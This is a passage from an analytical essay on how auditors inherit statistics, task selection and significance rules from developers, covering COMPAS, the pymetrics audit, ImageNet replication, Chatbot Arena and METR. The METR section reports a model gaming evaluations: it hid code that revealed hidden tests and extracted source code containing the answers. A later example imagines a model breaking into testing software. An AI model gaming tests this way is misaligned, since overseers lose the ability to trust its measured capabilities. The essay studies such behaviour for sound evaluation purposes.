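In the data Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for "high-risk", a score above 4 on a ten-point scale, was too low and suggested 7. Chouldechova found a significant imbalance in error rates at that cut-off too, so moving it could not resolve the disagreement about the statistic.

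It helps to ask how a court will use the rating. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which people rated high-risk receive the longer of two sentences. Among people who would not have reoffended, the gap between the groups' average sentences then equals the gap between their false positive rates multiplied by the extra length of the longer sentence. In the invented groups, if the longer sentence adds 12 months, people in Group A who would not have reoffended serve on average 1.7 months more than those in Group B. False positive rates are therefore useful to somebody worried about undeserved punishment, while the positive predictive value is more useful to a judge deciding how seriously to take a particular high-risk rating.

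The statistic also affects which mistakes in the data an auditor is likely to notice. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed the positive predictive value but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Each error rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders, so adding more reoffenders similar to those already in the data changes neither. The predictive value depends on the proportions of the two groups. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35%, for example, the same change in the reoffending rate would raise the predictive value from 55% to 64%. An auditor who corrected the dataset but recalculated only the error rates ProPublica used would have seen little change.

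### The pymetrics audit

In the COMPAS dispute, the critics chose their own statistic. The auditors of the hiring-software company pymetrics agreed beforehand to use the company's.

People applying for jobs at pymetrics's clients play short online games, and a model built for each job compares their play with that of people who already do the job well. The company claimed that every model it deployed met the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, each group's impact ratio, which is its pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate, should be at least 0.8. If the ratio is lower, regulators may look for discrimination. For example, if white applicants have the highest pass rate, at 50%, at least 40% of Black applicants should pass.

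*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit of pymetrics that Northeastern University researchers carried out in summer 2020. Four of its eight authors were pymetrics employees, although the paper says they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, the impact ratio, or the company's categories of race and gender. They also agreed not to examine combinations of categories, such as Black women.

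An audit that leaves out combinations of gender and race can miss large disparities. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women pass. Men and women both pass at 50%, as do Black and white applicants, so the impact ratio is 1 for gender and for race. But Black men pass at two-thirds the rate of white men.

Within the agreed limits, the auditors were thorough. They read the source code and found that it calculated the impact ratio correctly for the seven groups that US regulators define, and that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They then acted as a dishonest client might, supplying fake or one-sided employee data. They could make the program fail to find an acceptable model, but could not get a biased model to pass the fairness check.

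The safeguards that depended on people were weaker. The software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from uploading a model without checking it for bias. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

An audit that adopts the developer's main statistic can still examine the steps leading up to it, and the pymetrics auditors tested one such step. When players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so using the median could have distorted the fairness test. They filled the gaps in the test data in several other ways, and the model still passed, even when only the top fifth of players would have been accepted.

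The auditors did most of this work on one model, the only one for which they received the data. They also received the records of six other completed models, five of which pymetrics had picked at random from recent work, and watched a live demonstration. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the final report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, states that pymetrics passed, subject to the limits on what the auditors had examined.

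### The arguments over the audit

Pymetrics paid for the audit, but it paid in advance and could not suppress unfavourable findings. The auditors agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it publicly, and they kept their tests secret from pymetrics until the work was over. According to Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* page, Wilson had to sign a non-compete agreement before seeing the code.

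Wilson and colleagues expected people to object to the payment and gave two reasons for accepting it. Many academics and journalists can't afford to audit companies for free, so a rule that only unpaid audits count would shut them out. And unpaid auditing would exploit the graduate students who do much of the work.

Other scholars have since cited the audit as an example of a different problem, where the developer decides in advance which concerns an auditor may examine. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* looked at early audits of hiring software and the incentives around them, and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability.

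Wilson and colleagues had already answered the complaint about scope in their 2021 paper. Regulators themselves had proposed the four-fifths rule and the impact ratio, and hiring law is unusually specific about what a company must measure. According to the paper, pymetrics had been interested in examining combinations of race and gender, but a company that gives up some predictive accuracy to meet a standard outside the regulations could face a legal challenge. Wilson and colleagues also conceded that the four-fifths rule may put compliance ahead of other ideas of fairness. They had not tested whether the games predict who will do a job well, because as computer scientists they did not think they were qualified to judge that.

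A much larger study of pymetrics has since shown that an impact ratio can depend heavily on how it is calculated. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research. Across all positions, its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is comfortably within the four-fifths rule. This agrees with an analysis pymetrics had already published.

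Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position, because the federal guidelines apply to individual jobs. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 that was also statistically significant. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. To add some numbers to the example, suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70 of the Black applicants for the warehouse and 30 for finance, and 50 of the white applicants for each. It recommends half of each group overall, but the impact ratio in finance is 0.6.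 Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) says the researchers accepted the company's arithmetic but argued that the company had asked the wrong question. Harver, which owns Pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

It would be easy to conclude that the 2020 audit got the wrong answer, but the two studies measured different things. The auditors never pooled jobs together. They checked whether pymetrics tested each model before deployment on a panel of earlier players, with equal numbers from each group. Bommasani and colleagues looked at the people who actually applied. A model can pass on the panel and fail with real applicants if the two play differently. The auditors had said that the panel might not be representative, and took some comfort from the company's practice of retesting models after deployment,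 which they did not audit. (The later study also has gaps, since most applicants had not stated their race, and adverse impact alone doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.)

Sometimes a regulator imposes the statistic. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Bommasani and colleagues report that its official example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. If that reading is right, all auditors who follow the example may miss the same job-by-job differences, even those with no financial tie to the company. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) illustrates how fixed the format is. It defines the selection rate and the impact ratio, then reports both for a tool PwC had not yet deployed, using the firm's historical data.

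### Cheating and METR's three time horizons

The scoring rule can matter even more for an AI model than it did in the hiring data. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's usual statistic is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

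| How METR treats an attempt with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on which attempts METR detects as cheating and how it treats them, and prompts and task wording may affect how often a model cheats. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the attempts with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

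The confidence interval for the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, accounts only for chance under that rule, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An outside auditor who inherited METR's standard rule and reported only that figure would have given readers a ranking that METR did not trust.

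None of the rules directly shows what the model could do if it tried to solve the tasks properly. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may make the model look less capable than it is, while counting it as a success may make it look more capable. The standard rule is cautious for somebody who wants to avoid exaggerating AI progress, but lenient for somebody who wants to rule out a danger.

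The same difficulty could arise in the running example. Suppose that in 8 of the 86 tasks that the developer marked as failures, the model had found the answer by breaking into the testing software. The score is 14% if the developer counts these 8 tasks as failures, 15% if it drops them, and 22% if it counts them as successes. Counting them as failures would be strange in a test of hacking ability, because breaking into the testing software is itself hacking.

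METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own statistic had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### Testing a claim in its own terms

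Auditors still have a good reason to inherit a statistic. If a company says that its models meet the four-fifths rule, an auditor has to calculate the impact ratio to check this. A bad result on a different statistic wouldn't show that the company's claim is false. Wilson and colleagues go further and say that auditors should insist on clear criteria from the company in advance, because otherwise nobody can say what would count as passing. They think their audit worked largely because pymetrics had already written down what it did.

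Using the company's own test statistic makes it harder for the company to dismiss a bad result. Northpointe could reply that ProPublica had used the wrong measure, but a company that fails by its own measure can't say that. It also prevents the auditor from trying several statistics and publishing whichever looks worst.

The argument covers only the claim that the statistic expresses. In the running example, that claim is "the model solves about 14% of these tasks at the first attempt", and the auditor's result of 15 supports it. The claim that the model is "below the danger level for cyberattacks" is broader, because it also depends on whether first attempts are the right thing to count. An audit can verify the narrower claim without establishing whether it matters.

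Companies have an interest in presenting a narrow audit as an endorsement of the whole product. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) describes how HireVue, a hiring-software company, publicised an audit by quoting its finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. The auditors had examined one test for people early in their careers. HireVue replied that the auditors had chosen to focus on a single use, and that it had stated this in its press release. Critics still accused the company of using a narrow audit to make its whole product look good.

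An auditor can assess the developer's claim as stated and report a second statistic next to it. With the COMPAS data, this would have taken almost no extra work, because the counts that give the predictive value also give the false positive rate. In the running example, measuring success within five attempts takes 500 runs instead of 100, but a task-by-task comparison of the two existing runs would give the score for two attempts. If 8 tasks were solved in both runs, that score is 21%, which is above the pass mark.

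## When the auditor inherits the selection criteria

Every score so far, whether for one attempt or five, covers only the 100 hacking tasks that the developer supplied. If the model also solved 14 of the 20 tasks that the developer dropped as faulty, its full score would be 28 out of 120, or 23%, above the pass mark of 20%. The auditor could not discover this by rerunning the 100 supplied tasks.

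A developer can select at four points, and a rerun exposes some of these selections better than others.

| What the developer selects | How this could lower the score in the example | Would a rerun of the supplied test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that enter the test | It writes the kinds of task that its models are bad at | No |
| Tasks that it drops | It removes tasks that the model solved | No |
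| The version or run that it submits | It tests ten versions and reports the lowest score | Often, if the score was low by luck |
| Results that it publishes | It runs ten tests and publishes the most favourable | Only if the luck was in the model's answers and not in the tasks |

### Dropped tasks

Developers often have good reasons to drop tasks. If a missing file makes a task impossible, keeping it understates the model's ability. If someone left the answer where the model could find it, a success is weak evidence of hacking ability. The 20 exclusions could therefore have moved the score in either direction. Restoring them would lower the score to 12% if the model solved none of them and raise it to 28% if it solved them all. The verdict would change if the model solved at least ten.

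Honest engineers can still produce a lopsided set of exclusions. Suppose half of the 120 tasks have some minor fault that would justify dropping them. The developer is surprised that the model solved 28 tasks, so its engineers inspect all 28, find faults in 14 and drop those. They also inspect 12 of the 92 tasks that the model failed, and drop 6. That leaves 100 tasks, of which the model solved 14. If the engineers had inspected all 120 tasks, they would have dropped 60, and the model would have solved 14 of the remaining 60, or 23%, the same rate as on the original 120.

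An auditor who checked each of the 20 exclusions would agree with all of them. The bias came from the choice of which tasks to inspect, so the auditor also has to ask how those tasks were chosen. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was biased in the other direction because it looked at problems that a model kept failing. The same kind of bias can arise in a staff survey if the company follows up only with people who gave awkward answers.

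### Rebuilding ImageNet

An auditor who distrusts the developer's tasks can draw new ones by the same rules. The best-studied attempt to do this for an AI test involved ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image-recognition models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, then paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object, using the original instructions.

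All the models Recht and colleagues tested did worse on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 photographs, chance could account for only about one point. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. They had had the most tuning, so they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test set. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

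They also showed how much the selection rule mattered. For each photograph, they calculated a selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object in question. They then used different rules to build three test sets from the same pool of candidates.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
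| Match the selection frequencies of the original photographs | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten photographs with the highest frequency for each kind of object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets had correct labels, and each selection rule sounds reasonable. Yet the choice of rule changed the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst models that came after AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep learning boom.

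The matching rule should have been the fairest. Recht and colleagues measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original photographs and 0.73 for the new ones, so the new ones looked, if anything, slightly easier. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains what went wrong. About ten workers had rated each photograph, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate of the share of all workers who would have chosen it.

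A noisy measurement that is right on average can still bias a selection. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. Those ten flips can't distinguish the kept coins from the rigged ones, but if the person flips the kept coins again, only about half will land heads.

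With photographs, the effect works as follows. Suppose there are clear photographs, which 80% of workers would select, and doubtful ones, which 60% would select. Clear photographs make up 80% of ImageNet, because its creators had already filtered it, but only 20% of the raw pool from Flickr. Now take a photograph that 8 out of 10 workers selected. A clear photograph gets exactly this result 30% of the time and a doubtful one 12% of the time. If the photograph comes from ImageNet, the chance that it is clear is therefore

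0.8 × 0.30 / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.12) = 91%

If it comes from the Flickr pool, the same calculation with the proportions reversed gives 38%. Someone who replaces an ImageNet photograph with a Flickr photograph with the same rating will usually get a harder one.

Having more workers rate each photograph reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a simple model from Engstrom and colleagues, true selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Those in ImageNet follow the same kind of curve with α + 1 in place of α. If *n* workers rate each photograph, a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the rebuilt set has the ImageNet distribution, as intended, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. When α and β are both 2, the rest makes up 29% of the rebuilt set with ten workers per photograph and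 9% with forty.

To test the explanation on the real photographs, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers rate each one. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set, which had appeared to lead by two points, trailed by 4.5. Both figures rose partly because Engstrom and colleagues had recruited more reliable workers. The bias also showed up in the data Recht and colleagues had collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five ratings per photograph, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

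Correcting for the bias left 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop (±1.0) unexplained. The size of the remainder depends on the method. Reweighting the photographs by the new ratings left 5.7 points, a standard correction for small samples left 4.6, and a full statistical model of the ratings left 3.6. None of these methods accounts for some workers selecting more photographs than others whatever they are shown, which might explain some of the remaining drop.

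An auditor could make the same mistake with hacking tasks. Suppose the developer had a few volunteers try each task to measure its difficulty, and the auditor picks new tasks with the same ratings from a pool that is harder overall. The new tasks will be harder than their ratings suggest, the model will score lower, and the audit will be falsely reassuring. The auditor can guard against this by having new volunteers rate the chosen tasks again.

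### Reporting the best of several versions

Companies usually have several candidate versions of a model near the end of development. Suppose a developer has ten, each with a 20% chance of solving any given hacking task, and tests each once on the 100 tasks. The scores will vary around 20% with a standard error of 4 points. On average, the lowest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the lowest score will be about 20 − 1.54 × 4, or 14%. If the developer reports that score, its model will appear to be well below the pass mark, although all ten versions are exactly at it.

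The expected advantage rises quickly at first and then slowly. It is 0.56 standard errors for the better of two, 2.0 for the best of 27 and 2.5 for the best of 100.

A rerun can help here because the chosen version is unlikely to get lucky again. A model with a true rate of 20% would score 15 or lower about 13% of the time, so the auditor's result of 15 is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The rerun doesn't help if the versions really differ and the developer gives the auditor the weakest one but releases another.

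In 2025, a dispute about this kind of selection arose over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots run by the organisation LMArena. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them.

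Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions of a model on the Arena under code names and publish only the score of the version they liked best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found no private tests by academic laboratories, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. The ranked version was also not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

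To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. (Many of the team worked for Cohere, which made both of these models and competes on the Arena.)

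LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the platform had room for, and that larger companies submitted more because they made more. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised a score by 100 points or more, because the result depended on Singh and colleagues' assumption about how much versions vary. Their revised paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text and about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

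LMArena also said, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than chance would allow. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from chance differences. Even if every version is the same, choosing the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average (0.56 × 11), and choosing the highest of 27 gains about 22. LMArena's estimate of 11 points for 50 tests fits the same formula if the standard error is about 5, because the expected maximum of 50 draws is 2.25 standard errors above the mean. Quadrupling the votes halves the standard error, so the two sides may disagree mainly about how many votes each version has when its developer chooses which one to publish.

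The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and a developer that releases the better version deserves credit for the real part of the gain. But Singh and colleagues point out that late candidates tend to be about equally good overall, with different strengths. In that case, the Arena selects the version its visitors prefer, which may be no better at anything else.

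LMArena agreed to label some scores "provisional". If a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the label stays until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. New votes work like a rerun, so they will remove the luck from the winner's score, but they won't reveal the other versions' scores. LMArena had defended its policy by saying that it publishes only the released model's score. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, replied that this skipped the most interesting point, which is that the public loses useful information about how well vendors are doing if they can withdraw dozens of versions without publishing the scores.

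### Which results get published

A developer can also run several tests and publish only one. By the calculation in the first section, a model exactly at the pass mark has an 8% chance of solving 14 or fewer of 100 tasks. If its developer tries ten separate sets of 100 tasks, the chance of at least one such result is 57%. If the model scored low because the published set happened to contain unusually many tasks it fails, an auditor who reruns that set will get a low score too.

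Research on recursive self-improvement offers a way to see how common such selection is. In this research, an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself or to its tools, tests each one, and keeps those that raise its score. In the hoped-for case, it also becomes better at finding further improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what would happen if none of the proposed changes did any good. The system tests its starting version and then *N* changes on the same tasks, and keeps any change that beats the best score so far. If the errors are independent, the *i*-th score is the highest so far with probability 1/*i*. The expected number of changes that it keeps is therefore

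1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

For 99 useless changes, this comes to 4.2. The score rises by 2.5 standard errors, even though the true gain is zero. On a test like the developer's, with a standard error of 3.5 points, that is an apparent gain of almost 9 points. Chen and colleagues treat this as a reference point, not a prediction, because errors on a shared set of tasks are usually correlated, which reduces the effect.

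Chen and colleagues then examined how often researchers protect themselves against it. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers up to October 2026 whose titles or abstracts mention recursive self-improvement, and found 173. Of these, 114 described a working system and tested it, and 90 called their own system self-improving in this sense. They recorded 30 facts about each of the 114 studies, including whether it had a selection-independent evaluation, which means testing the final system on tasks that were not used to make any choice, including when to stop or which settings to use.

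By this standard, 54 of the 90 studies (60%) had a selection-independent evaluation. Another 14 used their test tasks to make choices, such as picking the version with the best score. Five kept only part of their main result separate from such choices, 8 didn't report whether they kept it separate, and 9 tested the system only on the tasks that guided its development. Only 20 studies ran the whole improvement process at least twice and tested the outcome properly each time.

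Chen and colleagues deliberately kept failures in the census, but only 1 of the 90 studies reported that its system had failed to improve as intended, and 6 reported mixed results. Either these systems nearly always work or researchers seldom write up the ones that don't, and counting papers can't show which.

The 60% figure is probably too high because of how Chen and colleagues collected the data. An AI assistant read every paper and proposed the entries. A human coder then checked a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answer came from whom, and sided with the human in 174. Among the 29 sampled studies that stayed in the census, the assistant had found a selection-independent evaluation in 66%, but after the disagreements were settled, the figure was 41%. For the sampled studies that called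 their own system self-improving, the settled figure was 45%.

Chen and colleagues used the settled entries for the sampled papers, but for most of the others the census still relies on AI-assisted entries that no human reviewed one by one. After seeing the disagreements, they clarified their rules and had the assistant recode the papers. Its result for the sampled papers then matched the settled figure of 41%. But the new rules came from disagreements over those same papers, so the match doesn't show that the assistant coded the others correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the census probably overstates how often researchers keep their test tasks separate. The settled figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 29 papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 59%.

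The assistant's mistakes on this question mostly favoured the papers it was reading. An auditor who used a similar assistant to check a developer's report for selection might therefore miss much of the selection.

### Lists, logs and blind tests

The simplest remedy for dropped tasks is a list of them, with the reason for each exclusion and the model's result. With this list, the auditor in the example could report 14% and 23% side by side. The auditor could also hide the results and have someone apply the developer's definition of a faulty task to all 120 tasks, which would correct the lopsided inspection described above. A list without results is much less useful, because the auditor can't tell from 20 plausible reasons whether the model solved 14 of the dropped tasks or none. Even a complete list leaves out tasks that the developer never wrote.

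For versions and runs, the equivalent is a log of every test, including those the developer abandoned. An auditor who knows that the reported score was the lowest of ten can work out that luck might account for about 6 points of it. Without the log, the auditor can't tell whether the developer ran ten tests or one. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which LMArena would publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

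That would be fairly easy to enforce on the Arena, because LMArena runs the tests and has all the scores. A company that tests its own models keeps its own log, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it is complete. The log is more convincing if an outside party receives each entry as the test happens, before anyone knows which results the company will like.

Blind tests take the choice of tasks away from the developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's blind-test programme, AI Technology Evaluation, began in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), developers take part voluntarily and don't see the data. Researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them. Developers can submit models and learn how they compare with others under the same scoring.

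The programme is still small. According to NIST, the first three tasks all involve image analysis, and PYMNTS lists their subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety video. None of these tasks would help the auditor in the running example, who needs hacking tasks. NIST has warned against assuming that results on so few datasets predict a model's general performance, and says that publishing a result doesn't mean endorsing a product.

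Blind tests also have a practical difficulty. If the tester sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer could record them, and the next test would no longer be blind. If the developer hands over the model instead, it risks losing control of its most valuable property. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments, which can in principle hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. Google DeepMind is itself a developer, so outsiders would need to be able to check that the environment works as described.

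An outsider can choose the tasks in a blind test as poorly as a developer would, but the outsider's mistakes are less likely to match the developer's or to favour it. The developer also still decides which models to submit to a voluntary programme. If it could enter ten versions in a blind test and publish only the best score, it would gain 1.54 standard errors on average, the same as on its own test.

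## When the auditor inherits the significance procedure

Suppose the developer's 100 hacking tasks are the right ones, first attempts are the right thing to count, and the model solved 14. Whether this is enough to conclude that its true rate is below the 20% pass mark still depends on the significance procedure, the rule for deciding how much of the result could be luck. The developer used the simplest rule, which gives an upper 95% bound of 19.7%. Six alternatives all give a bound above 20% for the same 14 successes.

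| Rule for calculating the bound | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, independent tasks (the developer's rule) | 19.7% |
| Wilson interval, independent tasks | 20.7% |
| Bayesian interval, independent tasks | 20.8% |
| Exact binomial bound, independent tasks | 21.0% |
| Normal approximation, correlation of 0.034 within task families | 20.5% |
| Normal approximation, correlation of 0.3 within task families | 25.0% |
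| Normal approximation, correlation of 0.74 within task families | 29.8% |

An auditor who recomputes the bound with the developer's formula will get 19.7% again and confirm the verdict. But if the auditor applies the formula to the 15 successes from its rerun, the bound is 20.9%, which fails the developer's test. If the audit report only compared 15 successes with 14, the rerun would seem to support the developer, and readers would not learn of the failure.

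### Bell curves and exact counts

The normal approximation treats chance variation as a bell curve and calculates its standard error, 3.47 points, from the observed rate of 14%. But the true rate could be 20%, with the score low by chance. The standard error would then be the square root of 0.2 × 0.8/100, or 4 points, so the approximation underestimates the standard error when a score is low by chance. With the 4-point standard error, 14% is only 1.5 standard errors below 20%, less than the 1.645 the rule requires.

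The Wilson interval corrects this by giving every candidate rate its own standard error. Its upper end is the rate *p* that solves

(*p* − 0.14) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100) = 1.645

which is 20.7%. The exact binomial bound does without the bell curve. It is the true rate at which a model would have a 5% chance of solving 14 tasks or fewer. That chance is 8% at a true rate of 20% and drops to 5% at 21.0%. A Bayesian who starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and then updates on 14 successes and 86 failures, ends up 95% sure that the rate is below 20.8%.

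The normal and exact rules differ by a single task. Up to 14 successes count as evidence of a rate below 20% under the normal approximation, and up to 13 under the exact rule. A model whose true success rate is exactly 20% should pass either rule no more than 5% of the time. It passes the normal rule 8% of the time and the exact rule 4.7% of the time.

Statisticians who work on AI tests disagree about how much this matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the normal approximation as the standard method at a time when developers seldom published error bars. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set, so ordinary sampling theory applies if the test has enough questions.

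Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that tests often have too few questions for the central limit theorem (CLT) to justify using a bell curve, known as the normal approximation. They simulated 80,000 test results with known true rates, on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which did better on small tests and are just as good on large ones.

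Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than the title suggests. They accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller's theory assumes a large number of questions. But one of Miller's illustrations uses a coding test with only 164, and specialised tests for dangerous capabilities are often smaller. Most later work supports Bowyer and colleagues. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) chose the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores after running its own simulations.

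Researchers agree less about the exact method. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious because its intervals are wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among several reasonable options and notes that its coverage never falls below 95%. That guarantee seems worth having for a danger test. In the example, the exact method is 0.3 points more conservative than the Wilson interval.

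### Tasks that come in families

The first four bounds in the table treat the 100 tasks as independent. The tasks come in 10 families of 10 variations, so they provide less information than 100 independent tasks would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent tasks. If each family has *m* tasks and the results of any two tasks in a family have correlation ρ, the design effect is

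1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The same expression reduced the effective number of auditors when their errors overlapped. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.3, it equals 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error grows by the square root of 3.7, from 3.47 points to 6.67, and the upper bound becomes 14 + 1.645 × 6.67 = 25.0%. The 100 tasks provide about as much information as 27 independent ones (100/3.7). A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would solve 14 or fewer of the 100 tasks about one time in four.

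The value of 0.3 is invented, but Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation in real tests. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school maths problems made from templates, with many variants of each. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small maths model's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, the same arrangement as the developer's families, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Intervals that assumed independence stayed about as wide, so the share that contained the right score fell from 99% to 51%.

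The correlation within templates was about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are grouped by software project, the median correlation across 129 AI systems was only 0.034. The hacking families are variations on one kind of problem, so they are probably more like the maths templates than the software projects. The developer's verdict doesn't hold even at the lower figure, and a correlation of 0.012 would be enough to raise its bound to 20%.

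The auditor can also estimate the effect from the developer's own results, using Miller's clustered standard error. When the families are the same size, it comes very close to

(1/*n*) × √(Σ(*k* − *k̄*)²)

where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is the number of successes in a family, *k̄* is the average number per family (1.4 in the example), and the sum runs over the families. Suppose the families had 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 successes. The standard error is then 3.5 points, much the same as for independent tasks. If they had 7, 3, 2, 1, 1 and five zeros, it is 6.7 points, and the bound is again 25%. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another.

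However, ten families are too few for this formula to be reliable. The families in the test may happen to be more alike than hacking problems in general, and the formula can't correct for that. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. When Qiu tried resampling whole templates, a common alternative, the intervals from 10 templates contained the right score 85% of the time.

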